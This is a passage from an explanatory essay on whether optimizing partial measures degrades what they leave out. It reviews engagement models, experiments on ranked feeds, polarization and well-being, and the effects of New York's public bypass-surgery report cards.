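With $v=3$ and $W=1$, two very different changes can double the length of a session:

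| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items seen | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 |

Session length is the same in the last two rows, but one change doubled the benefit and the other halved it. If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, it sees engagement rise steadily until sessions reach 15 items, at which point the net benefit is zero. If the content becomes any more moreish, the user quits.

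Moreish content may also be better. Suppose that $v$ rises from 3 toward 4 as $p$ rises from 0 toward 1, with $q$ still at 0.8. The net benefit then grows from 10 to about 11.5 as sessions lengthen from 5 items to just over 6, after which it falls, reaching zero at about 20 items. Optimizing engagement helps this user only when the optimization is mild, as the limiting form of the degradation thesis predicts.

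Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it either is more moreish than the best content or holds interest for longer but is worth less per item. A long series of instructional videos that could have been one short video is an example of the second case.

They also prove that engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value. If $p$ is never above $m$, and $v$ is always within $b$ of some value $v_0$, then maximizing engagement costs the user at most

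$$2bT^* + \frac{m(v_0+b)}{1-m},$$

where $T^*$ is the session length with the best content. With $m=0.05$, $b=0.1$, $v_0=3$ and $T^*=5$, the loss is at most about 1.2, compared with a best possible benefit of about 10.

In the model, the considered self decides whether to come back, which is a reason to trust return visits more than session length. But a return visit only shows that the user expects to gain something. In the moreish example, the user still opens the app when the expected benefit has fallen almost to zero. The model also leaves out habits, friends and changes in content over time, and it assumes that people correctly predict how a visit will go.

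### Why satisfied heavy users are weak evidence

In September 2026, YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reported that 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest social media users, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% chronological ones. The poll shows engagement and approval rising together across people, although preferring a type of feed is not the same as being satisfied with it.

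This pattern could arise without engagement improving anyone's experience. People may use social media more when the algorithm suits them and cut back when it doesn't. Suppose one person watches videos for 60 minutes a day and rates the experience 8 out of 10, while another watches for 20 minutes and rates it 5. The platform then starts playing the next video automatically, and both people watch for 20 minutes longer and rate the experience a point lower. The heavier user is still more satisfied than the lighter one, even though the extra engagement made both less satisfied.

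Comparing sessions instead of people doesn't solve the problem. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model with $v=3$, $W=1$, $q=0.8$ and $p=0.5$, the average net benefit is 2 for a session of one item and about 8 for a session of six. Longer sessions are better because they are mostly ones in which the user stayed interested. But if the platform raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.6, the average session gets longer while the average net benefit falls from 9 to 8.5.

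Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform check whether its changes that raise engagement tend to lower satisfaction in surveys and, if so, rely less on engagement.

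## Engagement-ranked feeds and political polarization

Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and how warmly they feel toward the other. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", asking people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 30 has a gap of 50 degrees. Ranking formulas that add up predicted clicks and replies do not include this gap, and many critics fear the formulas widen it.

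Engagement-ranked feeds could increase political polarization in two ways. People tend to click on things they agree with, so a feed that learns from clicks may fill up with like-minded sources. People also react to attacks on their opponents, so the feed may show them more hostility. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking made readers feel somewhat worse about their opponents, but they asked about each tweet right after showing it, and the feeling may not last until the next day.

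To test for lasting effects, researchers can give a random group of users a different feed for weeks or months and then survey all participants about the political parties. But such an experiment changes the feeds of only a few thousand people, so it can't detect an effect that works through what other people post.

### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues studied more than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. A random group on each platform had a chronological feed for three months.

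Compared with the chronological feed, engagement ranking showed less political content and less content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but more uncivil content on Facebook. Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feed had no significant effect on affective polarization, disagreement over issues or political knowledge.

The ranking also did not create the echo chambers that critics expected. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* notes that Facebook's ranked feed showed less political content from like-minded sources than the chronological feed did. People had presumably built their own echo chambers by choosing whom to follow.

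One weakness of this experiment is that participants could use other platforms. Fortune (2023) reports that users without the algorithm spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and other sites. Many of them therefore replaced one ranked feed with another, which would shrink any effect on their attitudes.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the echo-chamber idea in an experiment on 23,377 Facebook users from 24 September to 23 December 2020. They kept the ranked feed but, for a random half of the participants, lowered the ranking of all content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning.

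| Share of what users saw | Ordinary feed | Fewer like-minded sources |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Sources with the opposite leaning | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Sources with neither leaning | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Uncivil content | 3.15% | 2.81% |
| Sources that repeatedly post misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% |

Time spent on Facebook did not change significantly (−0.02 SD, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.00), and neither did any of the eight political attitudes that Nyhan and colleagues had chosen in advance. Seven of the eight estimates, including the one for affective polarization, were within 0.03 SD of zero. The eighth, which measured how closely people's votes and views of candidates matched their ideology, rose by 0.056 SD (interval 0.001 to 0.111). If anything, people became slightly more partisan when they saw fewer like-minded sources, but the change was not significant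 after correcting for testing several outcomes.

Nyhan and colleagues suggest several reasons for the null results. Politics made up only about 7% of what the median user saw on Facebook, and people get political information from many other places. Persuasion is also difficult, especially in the last weeks of a presidential campaign. For ethical reasons, the researchers reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, although an increase might have had a larger effect.

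Meta's involvement is a concern. According to Nyhan and colleagues, the academics took no money from Meta, the lead academics had the final say on the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. But Meta's staff helped write the analysis code, and *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, another study from the project, states that Meta paid the research costs. That study removed political advertisements and also found no detectable effect on polarization.

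Another experiment removed reshared posts from people's feeds. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) quotes the project's independent observer, who wrote that this reduced political knowledge. Reshares help posts go viral, and here they apparently also helped people learn the news. This is a modest example of a beneficial side effect, though it comes from one feature of the platform, not the ranking formula as a whole.

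### Switching the algorithm on and off at X

The Meta experiments removed some or all of the ranking from the feeds of people who had mostly used it for years. If ranking had already changed their views, removing it for three months might not change them back. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) could also test the effect of turning ranking on. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, and about a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological one. The study, run without X's involvement, randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

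The table shows the effects in standard deviations, with 95% intervals where Gauthier and colleagues state them in the text.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | +0.04 |
| Objecting to criminal investigations of Donald Trump | +0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
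| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | +0.01 |
| All opinions on policy and current news | +0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | +0.02 |

The null results for partisanship and affective polarization are fairly precise, since the published P-values imply intervals that extend no more than about 0.04 SD on either side of the estimates. But switching the algorithm on moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction, and switching it off did not move them back. For the combined measure of opinions, the implied interval for switching off is roughly −0.03 to +0.06 SD, which rules out a reversal of 0.12 SD.

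Gauthier and colleagues attribute part of this asymmetry to the accounts people followed. The ranked feed showed more posts by political activists than the chronological feed (27% vs. 22%) and fewer by news organizations (11% vs. 27%). Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who turned the algorithm on followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who did not. Someone who follows an activist keeps seeing that person's posts after returning to a chronological feed.

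This explanation is plausible, but the two halves of the experiment involved different people. Those who had already chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and got similar results, but they acknowledge that differences in personality could still matter.

A feed can change users' political opinions without changing their affective polarization, because affective polarization is measured by how they rate the parties, not by their views on issues or leaders. Suppose a user rates Republicans at 75 degrees and Democrats at 25. After seven weeks of new content, this user may rank immigration above health care and think less of Ukraine's president, yet give each party the same rating as before. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests in its summary that opinions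 on current issues shift faster than political identities.

The shift in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' opinions hardly changed. If so, the two sides moved further apart on the issues without disliking each other more, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. A study that measured only affective polarization would have missed these changes in opinion.

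The shift is hard to use as evidence for the degradation thesis, because whether it makes public opinion worse depends on one's politics, and optimizing engagement may not have caused it. The ranked feed did favour popular posts, showing ones with nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. But Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects also depend on the preferences of the platform's owner.

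### Slanted video recommendations

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues found that even heavily slanted video recommendations had limited effects on people's policy opinions. They were testing the common claim that YouTube leads viewers toward ever more one-sided material. In four experiments, nearly 9,000 people used a website that imitated YouTube and played real YouTube videos, with recommendations that the researchers had made either balanced or slanted.

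This is useful evidence against a strong, fast effect of one-sided recommendations. It is weaker evidence about YouTube itself, because people watched only briefly and on an unfamiliar site. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that results from simulated platforms may not carry over to ordinary use.

### Experiments that changed hostile content

The clearest contrary result comes from *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; revised version published in *Science*, 2025). Piccardi and colleagues changed how much hostile political content people saw, whereas earlier experiments had changed the source or order of posts.

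Researchers used a language model to check political posts for eight features, including dislike of the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. They counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features. Hostile posts made up about 11% of what participants saw in their ordinary X feeds. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 users completed one of two experiments, one testing the effects of less hostile content and the other the effects of more. Participants saw their ordinary feeds for three days. For the next week, a browser extension reordered the feeds of a randomly chosen treatment group in each experiment, while the control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

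| Experiment | Participants | Change in hostile content | Change in warmth toward the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less hostile content | 727 | −91% | +2.11 degrees (0.15 to 4.06) |
| More hostile content | 529 | +23% | −2.48 degrees (−4.79 to −0.17) |

Both intervals come close to zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. They are more convincing together because one experiment reduced hostile content and the other increased it, and feelings grew warmer in the first and colder in the second. Surveys inside the feed found similar effects on warmth. In those surveys, anger and sadness also fell when people saw less hostile content and rose when they saw more, but these emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey. The participants were not typical users, since all of them had feeds with at least 5% political or social content and had agreed to use X daily.

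Piccardi and colleagues compared an ordinary ranked feed with an altered one, so they did not measure how much of the hostile content was due to engagement ranking. Suppose ranking accounts for a third of it, and the effect on feelings is proportional. Since removing 91% of hostile posts warmed feelings toward the other party by 2.11 degrees, removing a third would warm them by about 0.8 degrees. If these ratings have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, that is 0.03 SD. The X experiment would probably have missed an effect of this size, and it is close to the limit of what the much larger Meta experiments could detect. Hostile content can therefore polarize people even though switching to a chronological feed has no measurable effect.

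Hostile posts did not get more engagement than moderate political posts, and reordering them had no significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes. But political posts in general got more engagement than non-political posts, so a ranking that favours engagement may still promote hostile content along with other political content.

Stray and colleagues tested a wider range of changes for longer. They randomly assigned 9,386 Facebook, Reddit and X users to the ordinary ranking or one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 election. Some alternatives promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts, while others added news from credible sources or posts that both parties might value. On average, the alternatives lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD and narrowed the thermometer gap by 1.5 degrees, with people feeling warmer toward the other side and cooler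 toward their own.

The effect on engagement differed by platform. Users spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. On X, at least, lower polarization did not require less use. These results cover only desktop browsers, but most people use social media on their phones.

Lower polarization is also a partial objective. Stray and colleagues' rankings slightly worsened participants' reported experiences on the platforms (−0.038 SD), mainly when the rankings added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. The rankings had no detectable effect on news knowledge, even when they added news to the feed.

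### What size of effect the experiments exclude

Nyhan and colleagues can rule out changes of 0.12 SD or more among Facebook users in any of the eight attitudes they measured. Among the participants, they could have detected a change in affective polarization as small as 0.019 SD. Cunningham, in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, puts the limit for three of the Meta experiments at 0.03 SD. He compares this with the 1.1 SD rise in US affective polarization over 40 years, which averages slightly less than 0.03 SD a year. The experiments therefore rule out an effect larger than about one year's average rise, or about four years' rise under the more cautious limit of 0.12 SD.

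Such conversions into years are rough. Stray and colleagues say their 1.5-degree change reverses about two and a half years of rising polarization, but at Cunningham's rate, their 0.027 SD change in the broader index equals only one year.

Cunningham, who used to work at Facebook and Twitter, argues that small effects in these experiments are compatible with a large effect of social media on the country. The experiments reduced each participant's political content by about 15% for a month and a half, while the participant's friends and family kept their ordinary feeds. He roughly guesses that the total effect is 10 or 20 times what the experiments would measure. Multiplying the limit of 0.03 SD by 10 or 20 gives at most 0.3 to 0.6 SD, about a quarter to a half of the 40-year rise. He also says the results are consistent with social media causing all of the rise, but that would require a multiple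 of nearly 40.

Cunningham doubts that social media caused most of the rise in political polarization. Polarization had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, and much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access. Other countries have not had a similar increase, and cable television and talk radio also spread partisan content. His estimate also covers social media as a whole, and engagement ranking is only one part of that.

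Participants' long exposure to ranked feeds before the experiments is a more serious problem. Nyhan and colleagues say their design can't capture the effects of years of earlier Facebook use. They found no sign that their results depended on how long people had been on Facebook, which is mildly reassuring. But at X, opinions changed when people started using the algorithm and did not change back when others stopped, so experiments that only remove a ranked feed may understate its effects. Affective polarization at X did not change in either case.

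Facebook's ranking was also unusual in late 2020. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes around the election that reduced untrustworthy news in ordinary feeds. According to Cunningham, Facebook had already sharply reduced partisan content before the experiments began. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair, but it is with a ranking that Meta had deliberately restrained, so the null results may not apply to the rankings Facebook used before or after.

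### Effects on what people post

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people also learn from ranking what to post. Posts that do well in ranked feeds reach more readers, and their writers notice and produce more of the same. Over time this could change the posts available to everyone, including people with chronological feeds.

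An experiment on individual users cannot detect ranking's effect on what people post. Suppose a politician has 100,000 followers and researchers give 200 of them a chronological feed. If angry posts spread further among the other 99,800, the politician will keep writing them, and the 200 will see them too. Both groups may have become more hostile than they would have been without ranking, but comparing them will not reveal it. Clementson's article is a commentary and does not estimate the size of the effect. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that creators change their behaviour in response to algorithms, and they expect their own rankings to reduce polarization more if a whole platform adopts them.

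A national rule could change the incentives for everyone who posts. In September 2026, Hutchinson reported in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that Australia's government was going ahead with a plan to make algorithmic feeds opt-in and chronological feeds the default. The existing experiments suggest that people would use the platforms less, but give little reason to expect a quick fall in affective polarization. If most Australians kept the default, however, politicians and media outlets would be writing for readers who see the newest posts first. Comparing what politicians and outlets posted before and after the change would then test Clementson's argument more directly than any of these experiments.

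## Social media use and well-being

Many critics of engagement-ranked feeds worry more about users' mental health, especially that of teenage girls, than about politics. Ranking formulas omit well-being too, but the evidence on it is less direct than the evidence on polarization. Most researchers have compared a platform's users with non-users, and few have varied how the feed is ranked.

### Effects of use and effects of ranking

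Experiments in which people leave Facebook cannot isolate the effect of the ranked feed, because leaving also removes messages from distant friends, local groups, and photographs that invite unflattering comparisons. Suppose leaving improves well-being by 0.06 SD. Ranking might account for all of that, or it might lower well-being by 0.11 SD while contact with friends raises it by 0.05 SD. Ranking might also be harmless, with the comparisons causing the harm.

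Such experiments are still relevant to ranking because ranked feeds keep people on a platform longer. If time on the platform is harmful, ranking does some harm just by increasing it.

### Associations across people and countries

In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski examined three large surveys covering more than 350,000 adolescents. Because results in this field can depend on which questions count as well-being and which background factors researchers adjust for, they ran a very large number of defensible combinations and looked at the whole spread of results, a method called specification curve analysis. The association between time spent on digital devices and well-being was negative but tiny, as the Oxford Internet Institute's *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing* reports. For a simple correlation, explaining 0.4% of the variation corresponds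 to a correlation of magnitude $\sqrt{0.004} \approx 0.06$, so a teenager whose use is one standard deviation above average would be about 0.06 standard deviations lower in well-being.

"Technology use" in this study covers much more than social media. A comment published by the Science Media Centre also pointed out that the study measured only how long adolescents used technology, and did not distinguish homework in the afternoon from scrolling at 10pm.

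In *Estimating the association between Facebook adoption and well-being in 72 countries*, Vuorre and Przybylski (2023) linked the spread of Facebook between 2008 and 2019 to survey answers from 946,798 people. If anything, people reported slightly better lives where and when more of the population used Facebook, though the associations were small and some were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This is evidence against a large harm that shows up everywhere. It can't exclude a modest one, because countries that were adopting Facebook were also changing in other ways, such as getting richer, and it's hard to learn much about teenagers from national averages.

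Neither study isolates the effect of ranking. The studies also cannot separate the effect of social media on unhappiness from the effect of unhappiness on social media use, and experiments show that this distinction matters.

### Paying people to leave

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,844 US Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections and asked how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Among those who asked for less than $102, the researchers paid a random group to deactivate and checked that the accounts stayed inactive. Deactivation freed about an hour a day, and people spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. An index of well-being rose by 0.09 SD, although mood reported in daily text messages did not change significantly. But news knowledge fell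 by 0.19 SD.

The researchers also compared heavy and light users, as a non-experimental study would. The apparent harm was about 0.23 SD, well over twice the experimental result.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes a far larger deactivation experiment, run before the 2020 presidential election as part of the Meta project that also produced the feed experiments. The researchers paid 27% of participants $150 to stay off one platform for six weeks. They paid the others $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the study compares five more weeks away with normal use. Participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious over the past four weeks. Allcott and colleagues published the same estimates in a journal in November 2026.

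| | Facebook, 2018 | Facebook, 2020 | Instagram, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the experiment | 1,637 | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Time away | 4 weeks | 5 extra weeks | 5 extra weeks |
| Improvement in index | 0.09 SD | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |
| Compared with a typical psychological intervention | 25–40% | 22% | 15% |

The published figures imply 95% intervals of roughly 0.03 to 0.09 SD for Facebook in 2020 and 0.01 to 0.07 SD for Instagram. The Instagram result is not statistically significant after correcting for the many other outcomes in the project. The psychological interventions in the last row include therapy and mindfulness training. The 2018 and 2020 figures for them come from different reviews.

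On the survey's scale, the average improvement across both platforms and all three feelings is equivalent to 3.8% of people answering that they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Facebook effect would move a person from the 50th percentile to just past the 52nd.

Effects differed by age and sex. Leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.111 SD among women aged 18 to 24, and by less than half as much in every other group. Leaving Facebook helped people over 35 more than younger adults. Allcott and colleagues had not planned these comparisons, and the Instagram differences fall just short of significance (P = 0.062), but they fit a worry about young women that long predates the study. All the participants were adults, so the experiment did not test effects on the teenagers at the centre of the debate.

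In phone data from some participants, people who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it on other apps. The Instagram estimate is therefore closer to the effect of swapping Instagram for TikTok, YouTube and web browsing than to the effect of quitting social media. As in the chronological-feed experiment, people partly replaced one ranked feed with another.

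Meta ran its own deactivation study, Project Mercury. In November 2025 Reuters reported on court filings by US school districts suing the company. According to the filings, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, and Meta ended the study without publishing it. A Meta spokesman said the company stopped because the study's method was flawed. The filings also describe an internal objection that bad press about Facebook had influenced participants' answers. This objection applies to some extent to any experiment in which people know they have quit, but it applies less to the 2020 experiments because their control group had also deactivated.

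### Asking people to cut back

Studies of volunteers can appear to show much larger effects. In *Social media detox and youth mental health*, 295 young adults chose to take a week's break from social media, and their depression symptoms fell by 24.8% and their anxiety symptoms by 16.1%. But the study had no randomly assigned group that kept using social media as usual. People who choose a break may be having a bad week that would have passed anyway, and they probably expect to feel better.

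The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn't Improve Well-Being* (2026) describes randomized experiments that asked young adults to limit their use for three weeks, generally to 30 minutes a day. Participants started at nearly three hours a day. Their well-being did not improve meaningfully compared with that of people who used social media as usual. Variations, such as interacting only with people they knew offline, did not help either.

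Dolan (2026), in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*, reports that most participants exceeded their limits, so these experiments tested the effect of being told to cut back more than the effect of cutting back. The four experiments were also small, with just over 870 participants in total. Even if all of them had been in one trial with two equal groups, the 95% interval would have extended about 0.13 SD either side of the estimate, before any adjustment for how people felt at the start. The experiments would probably not have detected an effect as small as the one from leaving Facebook.

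### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

Facebook opened to one college after another between February 2004 and September 2006, which created a natural experiment. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) combined the dates Facebook reached 775 colleges with a long-running national survey of student health. They used difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time between groups. If poor mental health rose by 0.12 SD at a college that had just received Facebook, and by 0.04 SD over the same period at one that did not yet have it, the estimated effect of Facebook would be 0.08 SD. This estimate is valid only if both colleges would have followed the same trend without Facebook.

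Braghieri and colleagues estimate that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. They convert this to a rise of 2 percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%. Under what they call relatively strong assumptions, Facebook would account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades.

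The effects were strongest among students whose age, sex and similar traits predicted a higher risk of mental illness. Diagnoses of depression and use of antidepressants also rose in that group. Students who lived off campus or did not belong to fraternities or sororities suffered more. Braghieri and colleagues take this as a sign that Facebook encouraged unfavourable comparisons with classmates who seemed to have better social lives.

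The college data are some of the best evidence that social media can harm young people, and engagement ranking did not cause that harm. The service the students joined had profiles and friend lists but no feed of content, as *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out. The harm seems to have come from students comparing themselves with the peers they saw there. A ranked feed might make such comparisons more frequent, or might replace them with videos by strangers, and these data can't show which.

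### Changing the feed while people stay

Of the studies here, Mandile's *The Dark Side of Social Media* bears most directly on ranking. It followed the same Dutch people before and after Instagram moved from a chronological to an algorithmic feed in 2016, and compared Instagram users with users of other platforms. Mental health worsened among the Instagram users relative to the others, which favours the degradation thesis. But Instagram also introduced Stories, posts that disappear after a day, in 2016, and the comparison cannot separate the algorithm's effect from the effects of other changes to Instagram at about that time.

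*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether people feel better without the hostile posts that engagement ranking can promote. The researchers gave 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit a browser extension that, for some of them, hid posts and comments a classifier rated as toxic. After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 SD worse in that group (interval roughly 0.05 to 0.25), and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points.

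Hiding a similar amount of randomly chosen content had no such effect, so gaps in the feed do not explain the result. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD. The harm was concentrated among people who mainly used Facebook or X and was close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where discussion is organized by topic instead of personal ties. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that people learn what their circle is arguing about even from a friend's rude posts, and that users felt cut off without them.

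The effect is surprisingly large for a filter that participants barely noticed, and it needs replication. For now, it weakens the argument that ranking harms readers' mental health by showing them more hostility. Hostile posts may still harm the people they attack or polarize their readers.

### Small averages and vulnerable users

An average loss of 0.06 SD in well-being could mean that using Facebook makes everyone very slightly worse off. It could also mean that 10% of users lose 0.6 SD, more than twice the benefit of a typical psychological intervention, while the rest are unaffected, or that 20% lose 0.5 SD while the other 80% gain 0.05 SD. A platform that looked only at the average could not tell these cases apart, but the difference would matter a great deal to a parent.

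Some results suggest that people react differently to leaving Facebook, although no experiment can observe the same person both on and off it over the same period. After four weeks away, participants in the 2018 experiment were more likely than the control group to say deactivation had been good for them, and also more likely to say it had been bad. One participant felt less stressed and more content. Another, a self-described introvert who used Facebook to socialize, felt very cut off.

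Researchers have had less success predicting who is vulnerable. Young women on Instagram and at-risk college students stand out as more vulnerable than others. But in the 2020 experiments, neither people who began with worse emotional states nor heavier users benefited significantly more from leaving the platform. These comparisons split people at the median, so they could miss a vulnerable group that makes up only a tenth of people.

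These experiments also measure the average effect of quitting Facebook while nearly everyone you know stays. A student who quits alone may miss invitations that circulate there, but if the whole college quit, people would send them some other way. Suppose using Facebook lowers each student's well-being by 0.10 SD, but being the only one without it lowers well-being by 0.04 SD. Quitting alone would then raise well-being by 0.06 SD, while everyone quitting would raise it by 0.10 SD. The experiments can also overstate the benefit of everyone quitting, because someone who leaves alone still hears news that friends found on Facebook and would lose that if everyone left.

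Braghieri and colleagues estimated the effect of a whole community joining Facebook, and their estimate is about 40% larger than the one for people leaving it in 2020. It would be larger if the effect of leaving while others stay understates the harm. But they studied students on a very different Facebook 16 years earlier, so the gap could have other causes.

### Whether the effect is small or null

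For Facebook use among adults, "small" is the better description, because the 2020 interval excludes both zero and an average harm of 0.10 SD from five weeks of use. For Instagram, "small" is still the better guess, but there is more doubt about the average and more concern about young women. "Null" fits the 2026 limits only in the sense that the researchers detected no effect.

These experiments did not measure the effect of engagement ranking, so neither word describes it. Facebook use fell 20% under chronological feeds. If harm were proportional to time spent, the extra use due to ranking would account for roughly a fifth of 0.06 SD, or 0.012 SD, which is too small for even the Meta experiments to detect. This estimate is uncertain because heavier users were not clearly harmed more. Any larger harm from ranking would have to come from the content it selects, and on that question Mandile's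 result and the toxicity experiment point in different directions.

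## Publishing the results of surgeons and nursing homes

Hospitals and nursing homes record far more about their patients than anyone publishes. In public reporting, a government publishes some of those records under each provider's name, and the published measures become a partial objective. Researchers can then check what happened to the unpublished qualities.

Public reporting could improve care in two ways. Patients may use the results to choose better providers, which raises the average quality of care even if no provider changes. Or providers may improve because they fear for their reputation or income. Providers optimize the measure only in the second case, so that case matters more for the degradation thesis. Publication alone is a milder incentive than the penalties and bonuses that England has attached to waiting times and quality of care.

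### New York's heart-bypass report cards

In coronary artery bypass surgery, a surgeon uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blocked heart artery. New York's Department of Health began collecting data on these operations in 1989. It published death rates for each hospital from December 1990 and for each surgeon from 1992.

Raw death rates would make surgeons with the sickest patients look worst, so New York used risk adjustment. A statistical model estimates each patient's chance of dying from recorded risk factors, such as other illnesses. Adding up these chances gives the number of deaths to expect if an average provider had treated the same patients. The usual formula for the adjusted rate is

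$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{actual deaths}}{\text{expected deaths}} \times \text{statewide death rate}.$$

If the model expects four deaths among a surgeon's patients, three die, and the statewide rate is 3%, the surgeon's adjusted rate is 2.25%.

Hannan and colleagues (1994) examined all 57,187 patients who had only bypass surgery in New York between 1989 and 1992. Risk-adjusted in-hospital mortality fell 41%, from 4.17% to 2.45%. Actual mortality fell about half as much, from 3.52% to 2.78%. The rest of the improvement depends on the model's estimate that patients had become sicker. Under the usual formula, these figures imply that the average patient's predicted risk rose by about a third in three years. Some of that rise could have come from hospitals recording risk factors more thoroughly once doing so lowered their adjusted mortality. Hannan and colleagues found that the model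 predicted deaths well at all ten severity levels they checked, but a model can pass that check even if recording habits change.

The report cards published mortality after surgery, so its fall is not an improvement in an omitted quality. Nor does the fall show that the report cards worked, because bypass surgery was getting safer across the country. *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) compared patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. Between 1987 and 1992, the death rate within 30 days of surgery fell by 33% in New York and 19% nationwide, so more than half of New York's improvement might have happened anyway. The remaining difference is harder to dismiss, because these rates are not risk-adjusted and so changes in how patients' risk factors were recorded cannot explain it.

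*Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery*, a later comparison of regions led by Hannan, also supports the programmes. Regions that published results or ran formal improvement programmes had lower risk-adjusted mortality. Between 1994 and 1999 the rate fell significantly only in New Jersey, the one region that started its programme in those years. But some of these regions ran improvement programmes without publishing results, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of publishing.

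### Whether surgeons avoided the sickest patients

The report cards omitted people who never had the operation, so a surgeon could lower a published death rate by refusing risky patients. Risk adjustment removes this incentive only if the model includes every risk factor the surgeon can see.

Suppose that 100 patients have diabetes, and the model assigns each a 3% risk of dying. The surgeon can tell that 90 of them have mild diabetes and a 2% risk, while ten have severe complications and a 12% risk. Operating on all 100 leads to three deaths on average, as the model predicts. Operating only on the 90 leads to 1.8 deaths on average, while the model predicts 2.7. With a statewide rate of 3%, the surgeon's adjusted rate falls from 3% to 2%, although no patient received better care.

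*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives two further reasons why surgeons might avoid sick patients even if risk adjustment were right on average. Differences in skill probably matter most for the sickest patients, so a weak surgeon who treats only healthy ones is harder to tell from a good one. A surgeon also performs relatively few operations, so two or three unlucky deaths can ruin a reputation, while equally good luck helps less. In one survey the paper cites, 63% of cardiac surgeons said report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

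Dranove and colleagues studied what happened to nearly 1.8 million older Americans who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994. People having a heart attack usually go to the nearest hospital, so surgeons could not choose who entered this group. The researchers compared changes in other states with changes in New York and in Pennsylvania, which introduced its own report cards in 1992. They measured prior illness by how much hospital care a person had used in the previous year.

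By this measure, bypass patients in the two states became about 4 to 5% healthier relative to other states, while heart attack patients as a whole did not. The chance of bypass surgery within a year of a heart attack rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points from a base of about 13%, and healthier patients accounted for the whole increase. One clear benefit was that sicker patients became more likely to be treated at teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues take as a sign of better matching between patients and hospitals.

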